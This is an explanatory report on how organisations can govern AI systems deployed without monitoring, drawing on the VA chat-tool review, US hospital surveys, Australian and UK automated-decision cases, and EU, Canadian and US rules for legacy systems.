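# Governing AI Systems That Were Deployed Without Monitoring

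## What is missing when an AI system runs without monitoring?

Some organisations start using an AI system without collecting any data on how well it works. The system may be predictive, such as a model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, or generative, such as a chatbot that drafts letters. Months or years later, nobody can say how often it is wrong, how often staff reject its output, or how many people use it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, and the vendor is the organisation that supplies it. Monitoring means any repeated measurement of a system after it has gone into use. Governing a system that was never monitored largely means deciding on poor evidence whether to keep, restrict or stop it, and gathering better evidence while that decision stands. Both tasks depend heavily on what the deployer failed to record.

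### The Veterans Affairs chat tools

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a health service for military veterans, the Veterans Health Administration. Staff there may use two general-purpose chat tools with patient information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. A clinician enters clinical information and an instruction, or prompt, and the tool drafts a note or summary that the clinician can copy into the patient's health record. In October 2025 the department's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), began reviewing this practice.

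The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI, according to VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The inspectors thought this finding urgent enough to issue the review as a memorandum on January 15, before they had finished their work. Two small teams had rolled out the tools through an informal collaboration, without coordinating with the National Center for Patient Safety, which helps to oversee VHA's safety programmes. As a result, VHA had no feedback loop and no way to spot patterns of errors.

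VA OIG published its full findings on June 11 in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The department could not measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work. Its system for reporting medical errors and near misses had no category for AI; the patient safety centre had asked for one in 2025 but got no formal decision. AI-written text in patients' records carried no label, so nobody could later find the notes that a chat tool had helped to write.

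Without usage data, the inspectors counted what they could. Over 90 days, 10,997 people were active in one staff chat channel about the tools and 4,835 in another, though the two channels probably share members. Staff had also built an application for sharing prompts, and the inspectors classed 79 of its 135 prompts as clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for something else. These counts are weak substitutes for usage data because a person can use a chat tool daily and never visit the channel, or visit the channel and never use the tool on a patient. The prompts are ones that enthusiasts chose to upload, and each may have been run once or ten thousand times. The inspectors could conclude that clinical use was real and that staff had a strong interest in it, which was enough to justify their concern, but they could not estimate how much clinical use there was.

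Looking for evidence of harm, the inspectors searched the error-reporting system, which receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and found no mention of AI. That result would be expected if the tools had never contributed to an error, but also if they had contributed to hundreds and the form had no place to record it. The patient safety centre's lead on AI told the inspectors that a safety manager might well file an incident under the patient's outcome without mentioning a chat tool's role.

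The inspectors had no VA error rate to cite, so they used one from a 2025 study of AI-written clinical documentation by Elham Asgari and colleagues. The study found a hallucination rate (false content presented as fact) of 1.5%, and 44% of the hallucinations were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The study used its own prompts and test material, and nobody knows whether the error rate in VA clinicians' notes is higher or lower.

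The department knew how to monitor a tool of this kind. It was piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. It had classed the scribe as "high-impact" under federal rules, which required testing before launch and monitoring afterwards. It had not classed the chat tools that way, although most of the shared clinical prompts did much the same job as the scribe. Department leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because the chat tools compose new text for a medical record rather than finding existing pages.

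VA OIG made three recommendations. First, the health service should review its current use of the chat tools, define which clinical uses it permits and who oversees them, and plan how to carry this out. Second, it should evaluate whether the scribe's safeguards should also apply to the chat tools. Third, it should add AI risks to its existing patient safety programmes and train staff to report them. The Under Secretary for Health agreed in principle with the first recommendation and fully with the other two, and set a target of April 2027 for all three, about ten months after publication. The department had already put a patient safety representative on an AI subcommittee and begun work on an AI category for error reports. None of the recommendations calls for finding out how the tools affected records they have already helped to write.

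### Six things a deployer might have measured

A hypothetical benefits office uses a classifier to decide 40,000 claims a month. The office has kept no record of errors for 18 months, so the quality of 720,000 decisions is unknown. The terms below describe what the office lacks, and each relates to a different question a manager or overseer would want to ask.

| Term | Meaning | Question it helps to answer |
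|---|---|---|
| Error rate | The share of a system's outputs that are wrong by a stated standard, over a stated set of cases | Is the system good enough to keep? |
| Ground truth | The answer that people accept as correct, and against which they judge an output | What counts as a mistake, and who says so? |
| Override log | A record of each override (a person's decision to reject or change an output), with the case, the output, the final decision and the reason | Do staff really check the system? |
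| Usage metric | A count of who uses a system, how often and for what | How many people does it affect, and has it spread to work nobody approved? |
| Baseline | Performance before the system came in, or at a fixed early date | Is the work better or worse than it was? |
| Drift | A change over time in a system's inputs, or in how well its outputs fit reality | Does an old test result still hold? |

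The measured error rate depends heavily on the "stated standard" and "stated set of cases" in the first row. If the benefits office counts only refusals overturned on appeal, it will miss every wrong refusal that nobody appealed and almost every wrong payment, since few people appeal against money they should not have received. If experienced officers decide a random batch of claims afresh, the office will probably get a higher and more accurate figure. The office now has nothing to show whether its error rate is 1%, which would mean 7,200 wrong decisions in 18 months, or 5%, which would mean 36,000.

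Calculating an error rate requires ground truth, which is expensive because someone competent has to work out the right answer case by case. An override log is cheaper but can't replace ground truth, because it only records when officers overruled the system. An officer in a hurry can let a wrong refusal stand, and a stubborn one can overturn a correct refusal.

Detecting drift requires at least two measurements. If the office takes its first one next month and finds an error rate of 4%, the rate may have doubled from 2% at launch or halved from 8%. Those histories call for very different responses, and the office can't tell from the new figure alone which one occurred.

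### Four ways for a record to be missing

When a deployer says "we have no data", it can mean several things, and an overseer should find out which before accepting the answer.

The most obvious gap is events that nobody recorded, which can't be recovered later. If a VA clinician notices that a chatbot's summary left out an allergy and types the note by hand, no record remains of the error or of the clinician catching it. Likewise, if an officer at the benefits office can correct the classifier's answer by typing over it, the file will contain the final decision but no sign that the system had proposed a different one.

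Sometimes the record existed, but a person or an automatic setting deleted it. Suppose the vendor that hosts the benefits office's classifier keeps its logs for 90 days. Roughly the last 120,000 decisions then still have a full technical record, but the 600,000 before them do not, and the vendor deletes the records of another 40,000 each month until the office acts. The first useful step is to stop the deletion, which costs very little.

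A record can also survive without being traceable to the AI system. The VA has this problem on a large scale. The notes are all in patients' files and the incidents are presumably among the 180,000 yearly reports, but nothing links either to a chat tool. Firms have the same problem when staff use AI services through personal accounts, because the company's files contain the work but no record of where it came from.

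Last, the records may be complete and attributable, but unread. The benefits office might keep its appeal decisions in one database and its classifier's outputs in another, both with claim numbers, and never have joined them. This is the best position to be in, because the records still exist and an analyst needs only a few weeks to examine them.

One system can be in all of these conditions at once, with its usage logs deleted, its overrides never recorded and its complaints unread.

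### Why systems go live like this

The fullest account of the obstacles to monitoring is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It defines monitoring very broadly, as any type of measurement, "potentially 'continuous'", once a system is at least partly in operation. A single check after launch would meet this definition, although monitoring in the stricter sense requires repeated checks. Tests before launch are not enough, according to the report, because they mostly take place in controlled settings and many AI systems can give different outputs for the same input.

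Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories:

- functionality (does the system still work as intended?)
- operations (does its infrastructure give a consistent service?)
- human factors (how do people and the system interact, and is the output clear and of high quality?)
- security (is it open to attack or misuse?)
- compliance (does it follow the relevant laws and standards?)
- large-scale impacts (does it do people good more widely?)

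The division helps explain how a deployer can believe that it monitors a system when, for governance purposes, it does not. An IT department will often watch operations closely. The benefits office could have a screen showing that its classifier answered 99.9% of requests within a second, without knowing whether 1% or 10% of those answers were wrong.

Several workshop participants said that cost was a barrier, and that long AI agent tasks and the need for human reviewers increase it. One participant thought that progress depended on either "making monitoring cheap enough to be practical" or companies paying more. Participants also complained that vendors see little reason to build monitoring that customers will not pay for, that customers treat it as an optional extra, and that companies gain a competitive advantage by launching first. Some organisations also have no one who knows what to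 measure.

The technical barriers are harder to solve with money. Rao and colleagues report a shortage of good ground truth, and cite work by Dolin and colleagues in which the correct labels for live cases are often late, expensive or unavailable. At the benefits office, for example, it may take a months-long appeal to establish the right answer on a refused claim, and a wrongly paid claim may never be discovered. Workshop participants also asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted agreed thresholds at which a deviation would lead to action. Without a baseline, drift is difficult to see. Participants also described logs scattered across separate parts of a system, and usage data that organisations collect but barely study.

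*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* provides a good list of obstacles, but it has limits as evidence. The participants were anonymous, and the quotations come from notes. The paper counts how often each monitoring category came up, but these counts don't show how often any one barrier stops a deployer. It also concentrates on generative systems, though it describes the concepts as relevant to other kinds.

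The Veterans Affairs case adds a largely nontechnical motive. One of the department's AI leaders told VA OIG that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which in practice meant the individual user. This has some merit, since the clinician knows the patient and can check the draft. But a clinician who catches an error fixes only that note. If checking is left entirely to individual users, nobody learns how often the system makes mistakes, because each user sees only a few of them.

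### How common the gap is

The best numbers come from American hospitals. The American Hospital Association, a trade body, surveys hospitals each year about their information technology, and since 2023 it has also asked whether they evaluate their predictive models with their own data.

The best-known result is from the 2023 survey, which Paige Nong and colleagues analysed in *Health Affairs*. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI models, 61% had checked them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2024 figures at 82% for accuracy, 74% for bias and 79% for evaluation or monitoring after launch. These figures suggest that accuracy checks rose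 by 21 percentage points in a year.

They did not. Both surveys asked hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated, with the options all, most, some, few, none and don't know. The 2024 headline figures include every hospital that had evaluated even a few of its models. The 2023 figures seem to include only hospitals that had evaluated all or most of them. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, worked from the same surveys and got 62.6% and 45% for 2023 on that stricter measure, which is close to the published 61% and 44%. Chang and colleagues give both measures, so a fair comparison is possible:

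| Hospitals using predictive models that evaluated them for | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| Bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Performance after launch, at least a few models | not asked | 79% |
| Performance after launch, all or most models | not asked | 58% |

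The share of hospitals doing any checking hardly changed, but those that already did some became more thorough. The last row matters most to an overseer, because checking one model does not protect patients whose care relies on another. It shows that 42% of hospitals with predictive models could not say they had monitored most of them after launch. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports slightly worse results from the same 2024 survey. It covers a wider group, including hospitals whose models sit outside the electronic record system. In that group, 53.3% monitored most or all models after launch, and 32.6% did none of the three kinds of evaluation for most of their models.

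These figures are self-reported, usually by the chief information officer, and nobody inspected the evaluations. The survey asked about "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a single check in the first month counts the same as monthly checks, and even the 58% probably overstates how many hospitals measure repeatedly. In 2024, 18% of hospitals did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models after launch. Chang and colleagues appear to have kept those hospitals in the denominator, in which case only about 3% answered "none" and most of the hospitals outside the 79% did not know.

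The results also depend on which hospitals answered. The response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024, and Huang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to reply. Those hospitals also check their models less. In 2024, 38% of independent hospitals followed up all or most of their models after launch, compared with 62% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems. The researchers weighted their results to correct for such differences, but weighting cannot correct for what the survey did not observe, such as a hospital's reluctance to describe its own neglect. The figures exclude federal hospitals, including those run by Veterans Affairs.

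Nong and colleagues also found that hospitals less often reported checking models for billing or outpatient follow-up than models for inpatient risk, and suggested that hospitals may wrongly consider administrative tools low-risk. An office that sorts benefit claims could easily make the same assumption. They suggested that hospitals may also skip evaluation because of cost, underestimated harm, a lack of technical capacity, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires it, as the Association of Health Care Journalists summarised in *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. These reasons overlap heavily with those from the NIST workshops, and they are also informed guesses.

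The published surveys give no comparable rates for generative AI, which is spreading faster. The share of hospitals with generative tools built into their record systems rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, and *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) puts the 2025 figure at 77% when tools outside the record system are included. The paper covers adoption, sources and uses, but not evaluation. The 2026 questionnaire (American Hospital Association, 2026) does ask what share of a hospital's generative tools it has evaluated or monitored after launch, separately from its predictive tools.

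## Should the system keep running while it is being measured?

A deployer that discovers it has no monitoring will need weeks or months to measure the error rate reliably, and the system will keep producing output during that time unless somebody stops it. At the benefits office, the system makes 400 wrong decisions a month if the error rate is 1%, or 2,000 if it is 5%. The office has to decide what to do before it knows which figure is closer.

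### The options on the day

| Option | What it costs | What it protects against | What the deployer can learn meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the system off for good | All its benefits, and a lot of money if the deployer later wants it back | Every further error by the system, but none by its replacement | Little about live performance, though staff can re-examine old cases |
| Suspend it and use the fallback (the way staff would do the work without it) | Slower work, backlogs, extra staff | The same errors, while the suspension lasts | How good the fallback is, and how good the system is if it runs in the background on the same cases |
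| Narrow its scope to fewer case types, or to advice only | Part of the time it saved | Errors in the riskiest cases | How it performs on the cases it keeps, which may be the easy ones |
| Keep it, with a human check on every adverse decision | Reviewers' time | The wrong refusals that reviewers catch, but no wrong approvals | How often reviewers disagree with it, if someone keeps a log |
| Keep it unchanged until a dated decision | Whatever harm it does before that date | The disruption of a hasty withdrawal | How it performs in normal use, if measurement starts at once |

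Suspending a system is usually better than switching it off for good, because suspension stops the same errors and the deployer can reverse it. It also requires no admission of fault. In 2020 the UK Home Office was sorting visa applicants with a "streaming tool" that gave each one a red, yellow or green risk rating. A migrants' rights group, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, challenged it in court. The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory but agreed to stop using it while it redesigned the process, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2020). Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* (2020) reports that it promised to finish by 30 October, less than three months after the suspension began. According to Computer Weekly (2020), it also planned equality and data protection assessments of the interim process, which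 was sensible because a temporary process can discriminate too.

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is a long-running example of narrowing. It penalises job seekers who miss appointments or fail to search for work, and it relies on a largely automated system. The system follows fixed rules rather than a learned model, but it raises much the same problem. A 2022 law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel a person's payments for persistent failures, but the system kept cancelling them automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people had lost payments unlawfully. The department in charge paused these cancellations in July 2024 and left the rest of the framework running. By July 2025 it had paused four more kinds of penalty, according to a list from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations.

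Narrowing works only if the deployer knows every way the system can harm someone. After the July 2024 pause, the system automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments under a separate provision for job seekers who don't get back in touch with employment services in time. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations did not pause that provision until September. It was still strengthening its checks that the pauses were holding as of its *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program* (2025).

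### "Nobody has reported any harm"

The usual case for leaving a system alone goes like this:

1. If the system were doing serious harm, somebody would have recorded it.
2. Nobody has recorded any.
3. So it is probably not doing serious harm.
4. Stopping a useful system is costly, and a deployer should not do it without a reason.
5. So the system should keep running.

The first step is the weak one. Suppose a manager initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the system does serious harm and a 50% chance that it does none. Finding no record of harm should lower the manager's estimate of serious harm to about 9% if such harm would leave a record nine times in ten, but only to about 49% if it would leave one one time in twenty. The Veterans Affairs error-reporting system had no category for AI, so it was probably close to the second case.

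Having some checks in place doesn't necessarily justify keeping the system running. Both Australian agencies involved had quality checks, but the unlawful cancellations went unnoticed from April 2022 until September 2023, when outside lawyers spotted the problem while advising on something else. The Ombudsman thought the checks at Services Australia, which delivers the payments, were unlikely ever to find it. Those checks looked for decisions that the law did not support, but the staff running them assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful.

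English law contains a version of the same argument. Courts in England and Wales have treated computers as working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. In principle, a defendant needs little evidence to displace that presumption, as Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains, but the system's owner usually holds most of the evidence. From 1999 the Post Office relied on the presumption to prosecute hundreds of postmasters and employees over shortfalls that its Horizon accounting software had reported, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* in Bentham's Gaze. Hundreds were wrongly convicted, and the UK government later asked for expert views on changing the rule (*Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*).

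### "Nobody can show that it is safe"

The opposite argument is shorter:

1. A deployer should run a system that can seriously hurt people only if it can show that the system is safe.
2. Nobody can show that a system is safe if nobody has measured it.
3. So the deployer must stop the system now.

The second premise is close to true, but the first is a problem. The deployer has to do the work somehow, and it may never have measured the fallback either. If the benefits office kept no error figures when officers decided claims by hand, the first premise would also rule out returning to manual decisions.

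Switching the classifier off can also hurt people directly. Suppose the remaining officers can decide 10,000 claims a month, which would leave 30,000 people waiting after one month and 90,000 after three. If left on, the classifier might make 2,000 wrong decisions a month, some of them wrong approvals. Being wrongly refused is worse than waiting, but switching it off would not obviously do less harm.

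The argument for suspension is much stronger when a system imposes penalties. Brookes reports in *Failure on top of failure* that a six-month review by the consultancy Deloitte could not assure the validity of the Australian system's automated decisions. The welfare group ACOSS had demanded the system's immediate suspension in December 2024, and treated the review as confirmation that the system was fundamentally flawed. ACOSS had a good case, partly because there was already evidence of unlawful decisions. Pausing penalties also lets people keep their money. The government loses some ability to enforce its rules, but no job seeker goes hungry because of the pause. Pausing decisions on new benefit claims, by contrast, would harm claimants, who get nothing if nobody decides their cases.

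### Who has to prove what

Both arguments depend on who should lose when the evidence is missing. The US Supreme Court gave a useful answer for wage law in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co* (1946). Factory workers had sued for unpaid working time that they could not prove precisely, because the records their employer was legally required to keep were inadequate. The court ruled that the workers had only to prove that they had done some unpaid work and to offer enough evidence for a reasonable estimate of how much. The employer then had to produce better evidence or accept the estimate. The court reasoned that any other rule would "place a premium on an employer's failure to keep proper records".

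The rule covers only uncertainty about the amount of harm, so the workers still had to show that there was some. By analogy, a claimants' group would first have to find some wrongful refusals by the benefits office. The office would then have to show that such refusals were rare, and it could not use its own missing records as a defence. The analogy is weaker where no law required the deployer to keep records, which depends on the rules covered in the next section.

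Putting the whole burden on the deployer has drawbacks too. Britain's justice ministry warned that making prosecutors prove that every computer device worked correctly could slow cases, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*.

The deployer should have to justify keeping the system running, because it chose to launch without measuring and is the only party that can easily start measuring now. It need only show that running the system for a few more weeks, with the proposed safeguards, is no worse than the best available alternative. Anyone who wants to withdraw a service that people depend on should likewise have to explain what would replace it.

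The burden should grow as warnings arrive and as months pass without measurement. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reasoned in roughly this way. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the Australian department should have paused cancellations at the first warning in September 2023, but thought it should have acted without delay once draft legal advice arrived in March 2024. The department waited until July, and the Ombudsman concluded that the department appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers instead of carrying it.

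### Keeping the decision correctable

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described this kind of choice as a dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is apparent, the technology is entrenched and change is slow and expensive. His example was the car, which people could easily have redesigned in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution.

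An unmeasured system is both poorly understood and expensive to change once an office depends on it. After 18 months, the benefits office has moved its officers to other work and built its routines around the classifier, but it knows no more about the classifier's errors than it did at launch. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, recommends considering limits on knowledge and limits on control separately. The office can address the first by starting to sample decisions and the second by avoiding further dependence on the classifier.

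Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that a mistake would be found quickly and cheaply, do little damage in the meantime, and cost little to fix. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, explains that he preferred options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. The benefits office could follow this advice by borrowing officers from other teams before hiring permanent ones, and by renewing the vendor's contract for three months instead of three years. Running the system without measuring it fails his test, because a mistake might never be found. Running it until a set decision date can pass, but only if sampling starts immediately and somebody has the authority to stop the system on that date.

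In a direct reply, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, the philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) argued that correctability costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some prediction of how bad the mistakes will be, since they might be trivial or rare. If ignorance really were total, a decision-maker would have no reason to prefer any option and might as well pick one at random.

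Croy's objection is right, and it matters in practice, because a deployer could easily spend more on checking a harmless tool than its errors would cost. But Croy also pointed out that prediction comes in degrees. Even without knowing its error rate, the benefits office knows what a wrong refusal does to a family, how many claims it handles and whether people can appeal, and it can use those facts to choose among the options.

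### What separates the options

Severity should mean the worst error that is reasonably likely, because an average can hide that error. The Ombudsman noted that Australian job seekers were already living below the poverty line, so losing the payment could be catastrophic.

How reversible a mistake is depends heavily on whose point of view the deployer takes. An agency can restore a payment with a few keystrokes, but the people who had lost theirs often had to produce detailed historical documents to get the money back, the Shepparton News reported. *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026) reports that in August 2026, two years after the first pause, the department was still identifying people to invite to claim compensation. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not saying how to decide who counts as affected, and that gap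 matters here because a claimant may already have lost their home over a mistake that the office can easily correct.

Complaints offer some protection while measurement is starting if the people harmed can notice an error and appeal. Otherwise, the deployer has to look for errors itself from the first day.

At 40,000 claims a month, harm builds up quickly, but the office can also draw a useful random sample within days. A high-volume system therefore needs only a short interim period, and a deployer that asks for a year should have to explain why.

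The last criterion is whether a working fallback exists, and deployers tend to be too confident that one does. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that workers who oversee automated industrial plants lose physical skills they don't use. An officer who has not decided a claim unaided for 18 months has probably lost some skill too. Before suspending the classifier, the office should have a few officers work through some real claims by hand, to see how fast and how well they do it.

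### Why a human check protects less than it seems

Having a person review every adverse decision is an attractive compromise, since the system keeps running but doesn't make the final decision in those cases. The value of the review depends on whether the reviewers judge each case independently of the system.

Suppose the classifier refuses 8,000 claims a month and 800 of those refusals are wrong. Reviewers who open each file and judge the claim themselves might catch 80% of the mistakes, or 640. If they do this for only one file in four and accept the system's decision on the rest, they would catch only 160. The other 640 people would still lose money they were owed, and an officer would have signed each refusal. Time pressure encourages reviewers to take this shortcut. Checking all 8,000 files takes about 20 full-time officers at 20 minutes a file, but only about five at five minutes a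 file.

According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), the barristers who challenged the British visa tool argued that it promoted confirmation bias because the Home Office encouraged officials to rely on it when making decisions. They also described a feedback loop in which applicants of "suspect" nationalities were more likely to be refused, and the high refusal rate then served to justify keeping those nationalities on the suspect list. Human review can go wrong in a similar way if reviewers defer to the system and managers take the low override rate as proof that it is accurate. The section on overrides covers how often reviewers actually defer.

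The office can strengthen the check by having reviewers decide before they see the classifier's answer, at least for a random share of files. This won't help if the reviewers share the system's mistake. For example, an Australian official who believed the law still required cancellation would have confirmed every unlawful cancellation.

### Three systems compared

| | Meeting summariser | Benefits classifier | Hospital deterioration alert |
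|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a bad error | Usually low | High: lost income | Very high: a missed emergency |
| Reversibility | Easy while people remember the meeting | Partial, and slow for the claimant | Often none |
| Can the person affected notice and appeal? | Yes, if they attended and read it | A refusal, yes; its cause, often not | Hardly ever |
| Volume | High | 40,000 a month | Every monitored patient, day and night |
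| Fallback | Someone takes notes | Officers, too few and out of practice | Routine observations by nurses |
| Sensible interim choice | Continue to a dated decision, with exclusions | Narrow, and have officers decide refusals | Keep as advice, restore full observations, measure fast |

For the meeting summariser, Croy's objection is decisive. Checking every summary would cost more than most of the errors, so the firm can keep the system running for, say, two months while it checks a sample. During that time it should not use the system for disciplinary hearings or any other meeting whose summary becomes the formal record. Someone who was not in the room may later rely on that record, and by then there may be nobody who remembers the meeting well enough to correct it.

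The benefits office can let the classifier keep approving claims and send every proposed refusal to an officer. This protects claimants from wrongful refusals, the error that hurts them most, but it lets some wrong payments through. Those can hurt claimants too, because the office may later demand the money back. If the office has too few officers to review every refusal properly, it should start with claimants who have no other income and use the money the classifier still saves to pay for more reviewers.

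The hospital alert, which warns staff that a patient may be about to get worse, is the hardest of the three. Its most dangerous error is failing to sound when a patient is deteriorating, and staff would never find that error by checking every alert. Switching the alert off might remove the only warning for some patients, but leaving it on might lead nurses to look less often at patients it has not flagged. The hospital can reduce both risks by keeping the alert and telling staff to carry out full routine observations on every patient, flagged or not. It should also immediately start comparing the alerts with what happened to patients, including those never flagged, and set a decision date only weeks away. If the ward doesn't have enough nurses for full observations, the hospital has no working fallback and needs to fix that before it can safely switch the alert off.

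## What do current rules require of systems already in use?

The benefits office may have broken a rule by never measuring its classifier, depending on where the office is and when it launched the system. Lawmakers who create a new duty must decide how to treat legacy systems, meaning those already in use when the duty takes effect. They can give deployers a deadline to comply or stop using the system, exempt the system until somebody changes it, or impose no duty on it. The European Union exempts many older private-sector systems. The US government set its own agencies a deadline of 3 April 2026, and their responses give a fair idea of what such deadlines achieve.

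### The EU's exemption for older systems

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on the vendors and deployers of "high-risk" systems. That category includes AI that public authorities use to decide who can have benefits, along with much of the AI in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Three articles matter most for monitoring:

- Article 12: a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime.
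- Article 26: deployers must monitor the system in line with the vendor's instructions, suspend it and alert the vendor and the authorities if they think it poses a risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- Article 72: vendors (the Act calls them "providers") must collect and analyse data on how the system performs once it is in use, including data from deployers.

If the benefits office had been under these duties, it would have logs for at least its last 240,000 decisions. It still might not have an error rate, because logs record what the classifier decided, not whether the decision was right. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a system according to the vendor's instructions, but it doesn't require them to check a random sample of decisions against ground truth. A deployer whose vendor wrote vague instructions could therefore comply and learn very little about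 how the system performs.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Stand-alone systems such as the benefits classifier now have until 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026). National Law Review (2026) gives medical devices as an example of these products, so the later date may cover many hospital alerts. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo argued that the delay only gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and wanted lawmakers to fix it instead of postponing it.

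Many older systems will remain exempt even after those dates. Under Article 111, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system already on the market or in use before 2 August 2026 has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The European Commission's Omnibus proposal moved that cutoff to match the new start dates. Under that wording, a private employer could launch an unmonitored hiring tool in November 2027 and never have to meet any of these duties, unless the tool's design changed significantly. The Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, apply to systems of any age.

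The 2024 text of Article 111 requires vendors and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030. If the benefits office were in an EU country, its classifier could decide another 1.76 million claims before then.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A deployer may have bought its system lawfully from a vendor that no longer supports it, and adding logs to old software can cost more than replacing it. But a change in design is a poor test of whether a system needs monitoring. Drift can make a model less accurate even if its design stays the same, and the system would still be exempt. The rule also gives deployers a reason not to improve an old system, since a big enough improvement would end the exemption.

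Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires vendors of generative AI to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Vendors of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). These marks could help a deployer find AI-written documents in its files, though they may not survive when someone copies the text into another program.

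### Canada and the US bank regulators

Canada's Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal departments, issued a Directive on Automated Decision-Making that took effect in April 2019. The directive covers systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020 to make or support administrative decisions, so older systems are exempt. Departments must publish an impact assessment before launching a covered system, update it when the system's function or scope changes, and monitor outcomes for unintended results. When the Treasury Board added requirements in April 2023, it gave departments six months to meet them for new systems and a year for existing ones. It amended the directive again in June 2025.

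A Canadian benefits office with an 18-month-old classifier would therefore have been required to monitor it from the first day, so the classifier would not count as a legacy system. The office's missing records would count against it, as the previous section described for employers who kept no wage records.

In 2011, by contrast, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on the risk that a bank's models are wrong or that staff misuse them. The guidance applied to models of any age. The regulators expected banks to validate both bought and in-house models, keep comparing predictions with actual outcomes, and review each model at least once a year. If a bank lacked the data to validate a model before using it, it was supposed to record that fact, tell managers and users, and add other controls to compensate. The benefits office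 should do something similar now.

The guidance was not legally binding, although a bank has good reason to follow guidance from its inspectors. Unlike most deployers, a bank can learn the outcomes of the loans it makes by waiting, because borrowers either repay or default. It learns much less about the applicants it refused, and the benefits office has the same problem with all its refusals.

### The US memorandum

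*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gave federal agencies a year to bring their riskiest AI under control. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run. His memorandum, usually called M-25-21, covers both existing and new AI.

The main duties apply only to "high-impact" AI. A use falls into this group if an agency relies on what the AI produces as "a principal basis" for doing something that significantly affects people's rights, their access to important services, their health and safety, or a few other interests such as critical infrastructure. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions on benefit claims, medical diagnosis and hiring. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must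 explain this in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. For every high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
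- let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate

The monitoring duty is loose. Agencies must test the system and have people review it periodically, "where feasible", in a way that can detect changes in the system or its setting. Vought set no frequency, sample size or maximum error rate. The impact assessment demands more in one respect, because the agency must state the expected benefit compared with its existing processes. An agency that never recorded a baseline will struggle to make that comparison with real figures.

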